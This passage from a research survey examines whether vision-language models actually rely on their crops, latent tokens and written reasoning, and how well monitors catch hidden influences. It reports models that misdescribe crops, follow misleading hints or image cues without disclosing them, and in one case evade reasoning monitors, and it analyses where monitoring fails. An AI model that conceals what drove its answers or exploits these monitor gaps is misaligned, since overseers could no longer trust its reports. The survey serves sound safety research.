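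The closest comparison is Pixel-Reasoner, whose example traces they used to prepare their own model. On V*, the share of runs with sufficient crops rose from 41.0 percent for Pixel-Reasoner to 75.9 percent for the new model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after the two interventions described earlier, mistakes in the text and crops from the wrong place:

| Benchmark | Pixel-Reasoner, text | New model, text | Pixel-Reasoner, crop | New model, crop |
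|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V* | −8.20 | −17.80 | −1.64 | −3.66 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −17.80 | −0.14 | −0.63 |
| HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −16.88 | −0.55 | −1.66 |

The crop effect grew on all three benchmarks, but the average effect was statistically significant only on V*. On HR-Bench, the effect was significant only for questions about single objects, at −2.27 points (p = 0.049) for 4K images and −1.93 points (p = 0.039) for 8K.

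The text effect grew too. On V*, it was about five times the crop effect in both models, so the new model did not shift its reliance from text to crops. Some of the larger text effect may come from the crops, if the model read them and wrote down what they showed. The reward may not be the only cause of the changes, because Liu and colleagues took their reinforcement-learning questions from DeepEyes's training data.

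A more basic weakness is that no term in the formula depends on whether the crop influenced the answer. A model can therefore earn the full reward by requesting a good crop and then answering from the original photograph.

More faithful traces did not reliably improve accuracy either, which is unsurprising if many crops are redundant. Liu and colleagues argue that faithful crops are still worth having because they let people inspect the evidence behind an answer.

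### Choosing questions that need the crop

Zhao and colleagues change the training questions instead. They generate questions about small objects in large images, and use one for training only if:

accuracy with the image and the correct crop − accuracy with the image alone ≥ δ

Here δ is the smallest improvement they accept. They measure both accuracies with the current model, so questions drop out once the model can answer them from the image alone. A second reward favours answering correctly without the tool when the model can do so reliably. This prevents the model from getting worse at answering directly, which would make the second accuracy misleadingly low.

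Before reinforcement learning, the model also trains on 1,000 example traces. Some show how to recover after a first zoom misses the target, or how to conclude that the question can't be answered. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting model FaithTWI.

To test it, they replaced the first crop with one that contained the target or one that did not, and checked what the model wrote next:

| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target | Correct overall |
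|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |
| FaithTWI without question selection or the second reward | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.9% |
| FaithTWI without the example traces | 0.0% | 96.3% | 51.9% |

CodeV's training explicitly rewarded zooming in on the correct region, but the model usually answered that the target was not there. Evidently, rewarding a good crop does not necessarily train a model to use it when answering.

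The last two rows suggest that most of FaithTWI's improvement came from the example traces. Without them, it did little better than DeepEyes, while removing both the question selection and the second reward lowered its score by only 2.6 points. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' claim that the choice of training questions is the main reason models misreport their crops.

The selection mattered more for accuracy. On HR-Bench 8K, FaithTWI scored 77.3 percent, and the version without selection or the second reward scored 71.9. With the second reward but no selection, the model almost stopped using the tool and scored 71.5.

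FaithTWI scored 5.8 points lower on HR-Bench 8K with the tool turned off, which is evidence that its final answers depend on the crops. Recognising a target in a crop doesn't establish that dependence. A version trained and tested without the tool scored 70.6 percent, so the training questions alone don't explain the result.

Accuracy was a poor measure of faithfulness here too. On V*, FaithTWI and the version without selection or the second reward both scored 90.1 percent, but they differed in how accurately they described their crops.

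### Making latent tokens necessary

Another approach is to remove every other route from the image to the answer. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) does this with a system called CVRR. The model reads the image and question together, then repeatedly updates its internal states for the question while rereading the image. Before it answers, the system keeps only the updated question states and discards the image states and all other stored information that depends on the image.

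The latent channel can't be idle in this design if the question requires the image. CVRR scored 81.2 percent on V*, one question better than the 80.6 percent of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Two existing latent-token systems, LVR and Monet, fell to about 36 percent under the same restriction, even after retraining.

But making a route necessary doesn't show that useful reasoning takes place along it. Park and colleagues found that in an ordinary model, the question states at an intermediate layer already contained nearly all the visual information needed. The model scored 75.4 percent from those states alone and 75.9 percent with the image states added. CVRR might therefore have simply passed that information on. To check, they trained a version without the repeated rereading, and it scored 12.0 points lower on V*, which suggests that the later steps do contribute.

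*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* leaves the other routes open and trains the latents directly. Its method, ReaLVR, makes the latents more similar to the relevant part of the image and less similar to features from other images. The training has more effect on latents that receive more attention when the model is given the correct answer than when it is given a wrong one.

The paper tested reliance by replacing the eight most attended latents, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11 points in ReaLVR and 4 points in LVR. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 63.7 percent for ReaLVR and 60.4 percent for LVR. The replacement test kept the other latents fixed, so it measures a local effect rather than the influence of the whole channel.

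### Teaching a model to check its text against the image

Lyu and colleagues compared three remedies for false statements in a model's thinking. Strengthening attention to the image barely helped. The prompt to check the image helped on scenes but was unreliable elsewhere. On charts, it raised recovery by 29.5 points for ERNIE-4.5-VL but lowered it by 14.5 for Qwen3.6-35B. The prompt also caused Qwen3.6-35B to miss about a fifth of the chart questions it had answered correctly with a true statement in place.

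Fine-tuning worked best. One version of each model studied recovery demonstrations, traces in which the model checks a false statement against the image and reaches the correct answer. A control version studied traces for the same questions that began with true statements. The table shows recovery on new questions, including ones where the false statement began with "Looking at the image", a wording absent from the training:

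| Version | InternVL3.5-8B, plain | InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image" | MiMo-VL-7B, plain | MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 43.8% | 70.3% | 54.8% |
| Control | 69.6% | 63.9% | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| Recovery demonstrations | 88.4% | 87.3% | 85.2% | 82.8% |

The control matters because ordinary fine-tuning also changed recovery. It accounts for 8.5 points of InternVL3.5-8B's 27.3-point gain on plain statements. It made MiMo-VL-7B worse at recovery, perhaps because training on traces that are always consistent with the image gives a model no practice at checking the trace against the image.

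This tests reliance, since the researchers inserted the false statement and checked whether the image could override it. Both fine-tuned models kept more than 93 percent accuracy after true statements, so they had not just learned to reject whatever came first. The test doesn't measure how often the image determines an answer when the model's own text is correct.

### Training attention and delaying the answer

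Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, add two penalties to ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions. They call the method Attentive-CoT. One penalty is higher when the model pays less attention to the image while reasoning. The other discourages it from settling on an answer too early:

delay penalty = log(1 + P(answer at this step) / P(answer at the end))

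If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 both early in the reasoning and at the end, the penalty is 0.69. If the early probability is only 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11. Because the training directly lowers the early probability, a later rise in the answer's probability is not independent evidence that the model now decides later. Sinha and colleagues therefore use this measure and attention only to confirm that the training took effect.

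A separate test measured reliance on the image by replacing it with zeros and recording the fall in the correct answer's log-probability during the reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ChartQA, the fall was 0.97 before fine-tuning, 0.60 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.83 after Attentive-CoT. Attentive-CoT therefore recovered much, but not all, of the reliance that ordinary fine-tuning had removed.

The gain over ordinary fine-tuning varied between tasks. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the fall in log-probability grew from 0.62 to 0.71 on ChartQA and from 0.32 to 0.48 on CV-Bench, a mixed set of visual questions. On CLEVR, a set of questions about artificial scenes, it grew only from 0.41 to 0.43. Yet on CLEVR the penalties substantially shifted attention to the image from the answer to the reasoning, and accuracy rose from 84.2 to 86.5 percent. Both accuracy and attention would have suggested a larger change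 in reliance than the intervention showed.

Sinha and colleagues also masked the relevant region in 500 images. Confidence in the correct answer fell by 59.9 points on CLEVR after Attentive-CoT and by 28.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The larger drop suggests that the model relies more on the image after Attentive-CoT, but masking an irrelevant region would show how much of the drop came from simply altering the image. None of these tests measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

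### Reasoning before a tool call

Hu and colleagues noticed that traces with more tool calls contained less reasoning before each call, averaging 623 tokens in traces with one call and 161 in traces with four or more. They kept the traces that had at least four calls and the most reasoning per call, which made up about a quarter of the original training text. They then trained a model on this smaller set for more rounds and applied the same reinforcement learning as before.

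Accuracy rose from 66.2 to 69.8 percent. A random selection with a similar mix of tools, sources and trace lengths scored 68.4 percent, so the amount of reasoning before each call explains at most part of the gain. Another test used the same examples but cut out the middle of the reasoning before each call. Accuracy fell from 67.9 to 65.9 percent, which suggests the content of that reasoning matters.

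The model trained on the selected traces gained 1.2 points from having tools available, while the model trained on all the traces lost 2.7. The first model also interpreted and used successful code results correctly more often, according to the judge model GPT-6.1 Sol. On the maths benchmark MathVista, it did so in 71.3 percent of cases, compared with 41.9 percent for the model trained on all the traces.

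Hu and colleagues did not replace any tool results, so none of this directly measures how much the models relied on what the tools returned. A judge can see that an answer agrees with a result, but not whether the model would have given the same answer without it. Longer reasoning before a call might help a model ask for information it needs. It might also let the model settle on an answer before the result arrives and use the result only to confirm it. Giving both models the same falsified results would help distinguish these possibilities.

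## What the measurements mean for monitoring

A monitor is a person or another model that reads a trace to find out what drove an answer or whether the model misbehaved. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model followed a hint. A channel can have a large causal effect on the answer without being informative to read, and a channel with no effect can still be worth reading.

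### Four combinations

*A channel can drive the answer and be readable.* *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) studies models that answer questions about text drawn in images. When the researchers shortened a model's written thinking, the shortened text kept 58 to 97 percent of the benefit if it still stated the answer, and gave no significant benefit if it didn't. The models adopted a correct answer placed in their thinking at least 90 percent of the time, but a wrong one from the same evidence at most 37 percent of the time, so they were not simply copying. A monitor can read the words that mattered here, although a stated answer reveals little about why the model chose it.

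*A channel can drive the answer even if people can't read it.* In Park and colleagues' system CVRR, the image can affect the answer only through a set of unreadable vectors.

*An idle channel can correctly describe the cause of the answer.* Suppose a professor's suggestion in the prompt makes a model nearly certain of option C before it writes anything. The model then writes, "I will go with the professor's answer." Deleting that sentence would leave the answer at C, so the sentence is idle. It is still true, since the suggestion produced both the sentence and the answer. The sentence is therefore worth reading even though it doesn't cause the answer.

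*A channel that doesn't affect the answer can still appear to.* DeepEyes described a glove's colour and texture after receiving a crop of random pixels, so the crop appeared to have settled the question. Conclusions written in the thoughts can also mislead. When Lyu and colleagues planted a false statement, about a quarter of the thoughts that settled on the false answer were still followed by the correct final answer. In those runs, the model typically started the task again after its thoughts and answered from the image, so a monitor that read only the thoughts would have predicted the wrong answer.

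Replacing a channel's content shows how much the channel affects the answer, but not how monitorable the channel is. To measure monitorability, the experimenter has to know what drove each answer and compare that with the monitor's verdict.

### The argument from necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring written reasoning might work: models often think out loud even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks they may have to. The first reason is less dependable because training could change the habit or a model could learn to override it. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

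The second reason supports a stronger argument, which needs four premises:

1. The most serious misbehaviour requires long reasoning, for example to plan ahead and avoid detection.
2. A model can't do long reasoning inside a single pass through its layers, so it has to write intermediate results down and read them back.
3. People can understand what it writes, because the model learned language from human text.
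4. What it writes includes the part that would reveal the misbehaviour.

Korbak and colleagues defend the first three premises with qualifications. They think the first is likely to hold for many of the worst risks but are not certain, because some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with important tasks. They also say the fourth may fail, because a model could write down only harmless-looking steps and do the rest internally.

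*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the second premise precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can do between two readable points. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers in pairs takes two steps, because the first two additions can happen together. The depth is at most 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

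In an ordinary model, each written token ends one stretch of unreadable computation and begins another. A latent token doesn't end the stretch, so a block of 12 can lengthen the longest unreadable stretch by about 12 forward passes.

### Whether the argument survives other channels

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a test for which points count as readable. The model must first have learned to produce human-understandable content there. Developers must not then add outputs that have no established meaning, or train the model to use the outputs as a code for another kind of data. Training also must not pass gradients (signals for how to change the content) back through that point.

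Applied to the channels in this report, these criteria give the following results:

| Channel | Does it end an unreadable stretch? |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | Yes |
| Requested crop or tool result | Yes, since the model writes a request and a program returns content that people can inspect |
| Generated image | Yes in principle, but Sheffield and colleagues call reasoning in several media "somewhat more fraught" |
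| Latent visual token | No |

A weaker form of the argument still holds. Long reasoning has to leave the single pass through some channel, but that channel need not be the text. If a model could do the same work in latent tokens, removing its written thoughts might change nothing, as in the redundant case of the glove example. An experimenter would have to disable the latent channel to find out whether the model then needs the text. This concern applies mostly to future systems, since the contents of latent visual tokens have so far had little effect on answers in most systems tested. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has also said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

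Even where long reasoning has to use text, the argument doesn't cover influences that require no long reasoning. A model can recognise a face, a background or a mark beside an answer option in a single pass, and a bias from such a feature can determine the answer without the model needing to write about it.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested monitoring of models that reason in vectors instead of words. They compared versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small text-only model, that reason in written steps with versions that reason in latent vectors. They trained all the versions to rely on a suggested answer to varying degrees, and tested whether monitors could detect when the suggestion had changed the answer.

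In maths, written reasoning helped the monitor because the hint's influence often left a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. The answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79 percent of hint-driven cases and 4 percent of the others. On everyday questions, written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26 percent of hint-driven cases and 7 percent of the others.

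Ferreira and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. The table shows how well monitors did on new datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Monitor | Maths | Everyday questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text monitor, written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe, written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Probe, latent system CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Probe, latent system SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.53 |

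Monitoring may therefore still be possible without readable text, at least for a developer with access to the model's internals. But following a suggestion doesn't require long reasoning, so this experiment doesn't test the argument from necessity.

### Scoring a monitor

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose planting a known influence and checking whether a monitor can detect it from the trace. Their score combines sensitivity, the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, with specificity, the share of other answers that it leaves alone. In its simplest form:

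score = sensitivity × specificity

A perfect monitor scores 1. One that flags everything scores 0, because its specificity is 0. One that flags half the answers at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The full version also allows for answers that match the hint by chance. Suppose a model chooses the hinted option in 60 percent of runs with the hint and 10 percent without it. The hint's total effect is 50 percentage points, so at least 50 of every 60 matching answers are due to the hint. The other ten might have occurred anyway, so a monitor shouldn't lose points for not flagging them.

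### Misleading hints on image-only problems

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues applied this method to the vision-only problems in *MathVerse*. They added a written hint that suggested a wrong answer. They attributed the hint to a Stanford professor, the user or a bribed member of staff, or hid it in a line of debugging output. The text contained nothing needed to solve the problem, so a shift towards the hinted answer showed that the model was relying on the text over the image.

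They tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL at 7 and 32 billion parameters and the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking at 8 and 32 billion. Each model answered every question ten times with the hint and ten times without it. They kept only the questions that a model got right in more than half of its runs without the hint. The professor, user and bribery hints consistently shifted answers, and the professor hint had more influence than the user hint. The debugging hint had a positive effect in fewer than 10 percent of cases for most models, too few for a reliable monitorability score.

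Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the traces in two roles:

- *As a hint monitor*, it received the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer.
- *As a modality monitor*, it knew nothing about a hint and judged whether the reasoning relied on the image.

The hint monitor did better on the reasoning-trained models, and the modality monitor did better on the instruction-tuned ones. Two traces show why.

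In the first case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55 degrees, found that this was not an option, and answered 90 degrees, as the bribery hint suggested. The trace never mentioned the hint, so the hint monitor classified the model as having ignored it. The modality monitor detected that the answer did not follow from the calculation and classified the model as not having relied on the image.

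In the second case, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of 2√3 from the diagram and confirmed it by another method. It then wrote that it should follow the professor, and answered 6. The hint monitor caught this easily. The modality monitor judged that the answer was grounded in the image, because nearly all the reasoning referred to the diagram.

A long trace can therefore look grounded because it contains many accurate statements about the image, even if a single sentence near the end determines the answer. But the reason the model changed its answer was explicit in the second trace, and the modality monitor had instructions to judge an answer ungrounded if it contradicted the model's observations of the image. So the monitor made an error that a better one could have avoided.

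Switching monitors did not generally solve the problem. InternVL3-38B scored lower than the original monitor on the modality task, and GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same. But the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini with only one hint and two models, so a much stronger monitor might still do better. The modality task is the more realistic of the two tasks because, in ordinary use, the hint is rarely known in advance.

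### Influences that models leave out

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) compared biases from text and images. Models were asked which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The text biases included a written hint and an asterisk beside one option, while the image biases included a hint drawn on the picture and a thicker box around one object. When a bias changed an answer, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on it.

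Models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged biases much more often than other models, whose rate was close to zero no matter how strong the bias was. Even the reinforcement-learning models mentioned image biases less often than text biases, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box.

The contrast was starker between two other image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the background can suggest the wrong type of bird. In CelebA, a celebrity's gender can suggest the wrong hair colour, because blond hair is more common among the women in the dataset. The 12 models acknowledged relying on the background in 41 to 94 percent of the relevant Waterbirds cases. On CelebA, 11 models never acknowledged relying on gender, and the twelfth did so in 1 percent of cases.

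Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use. Habitat is a sensible clue to a bird's type, but it would look odd to admit judging hair colour by gender. The CelebA result may overstate how much the models left out. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 92 percent accurate when gender and hair colour followed the usual pattern and 82 percent when they didn't, but the two groups contain different people. Some of the gap could come from harder photographs in the second group, in which case there was less gender bias to report.

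They also found traces in which the model reasons towards the correct answer and then switches to a different one without explanation. Like the contradictions in Ferreira and colleagues' maths problems, these switches can alert a monitor even when the trace contains no mention of the bias. The switches were less common with image biases, where monitors most need another signal.

### Naming a cue without resisting it

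If models name misleading cues more often, they might also be expected to resist them better. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, show that this need not be true. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 scenes of coloured polygons whose questions it could answer correctly. In one condition, marks on the image endorsed a wrong answer. In the other, a written hint endorsed it as well:

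| Result | Marks on the image | Marks and written hint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Did so without mentioning either cue | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Silent errors fell from 80 to 12 percent, while errors overall rose from 88 to 98 percent. The fall in silent errors is the firmer result, because the rise in overall errors is no longer statistically clear after correcting for the study's 24 comparisons. Three of the four models showed the same pattern on polygons. On recoloured photographs, silent errors and overall errors both rose in all four models.

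Most of the acknowledgments were also incomplete. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the written hint, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. If any mention counted as disclosing the influence, 43 of the 49 would qualify. Yet 41 of the 49 left out the marks, which had misled the model on their own in 44 scenes.

Asking a model for its evidence and for any cues it noticed didn't reliably reduce errors. On 40 polygon scenes, the request reduced silent errors from six to zero but left total errors at 39. On 65 recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83.1 to 95.4 percent.

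Newer commercial models differed in whether they acknowledged the cues they followed. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions from BLINK and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged them every time. The samples are too small and the tasks too different to rank the models.

### False alarms and retraining

A monitor can misjudge a model's reasons even when the model describes them openly. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model states that it used a misleading cue and the monitor treats this as reasonable.

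False alarms, the opposite error, were more common. Their estimated rate is the share of answers that the monitor flagged multiplied by the share that the cue left unchanged, which gives 54.7 percent for Qwen3-14B. The estimate equals the true rate only if the monitor flags changed and unchanged answers equally often, but it suggests that false alarms could make up much of a monitor's workload.

Training can also make a trace less useful to monitors without lowering the model's scores. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that training shapes written reasoning to produce rewarded answers, which is not what a monitor uses it for. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate, from 0 to 4, how complete and understandable its reasoning was. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the rating fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after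 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200.

Further training recovered 56.3 percent of that loss while keeping 80.2 percent of the savings in length. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output more likely than other reasoning for the same question does:

reward = [log P(output, own reasoning) − log average P(output, each sampled reasoning)] / output length

The reward encourages the output to depend on the particular reasoning before it, so one kind of training can increase both causal weight and monitorability, even though they are different properties. The rating doesn't show whether a monitor would catch a particular hidden influence, so that needs a separate test.

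### A worked example

In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, and a hint drives 200 of them. A monitor reads the text of every trace:

| | Hint-driven | Not hint-driven | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 110 | 720 | 830 |

The monitor's recall (also called sensitivity) is 90/200, or 45 percent. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/170, or 53 percent. Its specificity is 720/800, or 90 percent. Its score in the simple version of the metric is therefore 0.45 × 0.90, or about 0.41.

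The developer then runs a swap test on each of the 830 unflagged answers. The test replaces the text containing the hint with neutral text, runs the model again and flags the answer if it changes. Suppose this catches 77 of the 110 missed cases. It misses the other 33 because the model happens to give the same answer without the hint. Recall rises to (90 + 77)/200, or 83.5 percent.

Swap tests require 830 extra runs, or about 11 for each additional case caught. They also produce false alarms, because some answers change between runs by chance. Without these chance changes, precision rises to 167/247, or 68 percent. If 10 percent of the 720 unaffected answers also changed by chance, there would be 72 more false alarms, and precision would fall to 167/319, or 52 percent. Repeating each test would reduce false alarms but multiply the number of runs.

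A developer who only needs to estimate how much the monitor misses can test a random tenth of the unflagged answers. If 8 of 83 changed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that would change is about 5 to 18 percent. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but testing only a tenth of the answers leaves most of the individual cases unfound.

### A procedure for monitoring

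1. *List the channels.* Include the question text, the images, every crop and tool result, and any latent tokens. Record which ones people can read and which can carry reasoning from one pass to the next.

2. *Measure their effects.* Replace the content of each channel with several alternatives on the tasks the model will perform. Test pairs that may be redundant together, especially written thoughts and latent tokens, and rerun the unedited model to measure ordinary variation.

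3. *Choose what to read.* Plant known influences in both text and images, then test which channels let a monitor detect them. Keep an idle channel if it improves detection. Score mentions of text and image cues separately, and have the monitor check whether the final answer follows from the reasoning.

4. *Spot-check by intervention.* Run swap tests on a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate what the monitor misses. Test more answers where a mistake would be costly or where the main channel is unreadable.

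5. *Repeat after each retraining.* Use the same questions, replacements and monitor, so that any difference comes from the model. If monitorability has fallen, the developer can go back to an earlier version, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, or run more swap tests to make up for what the monitor now misses.
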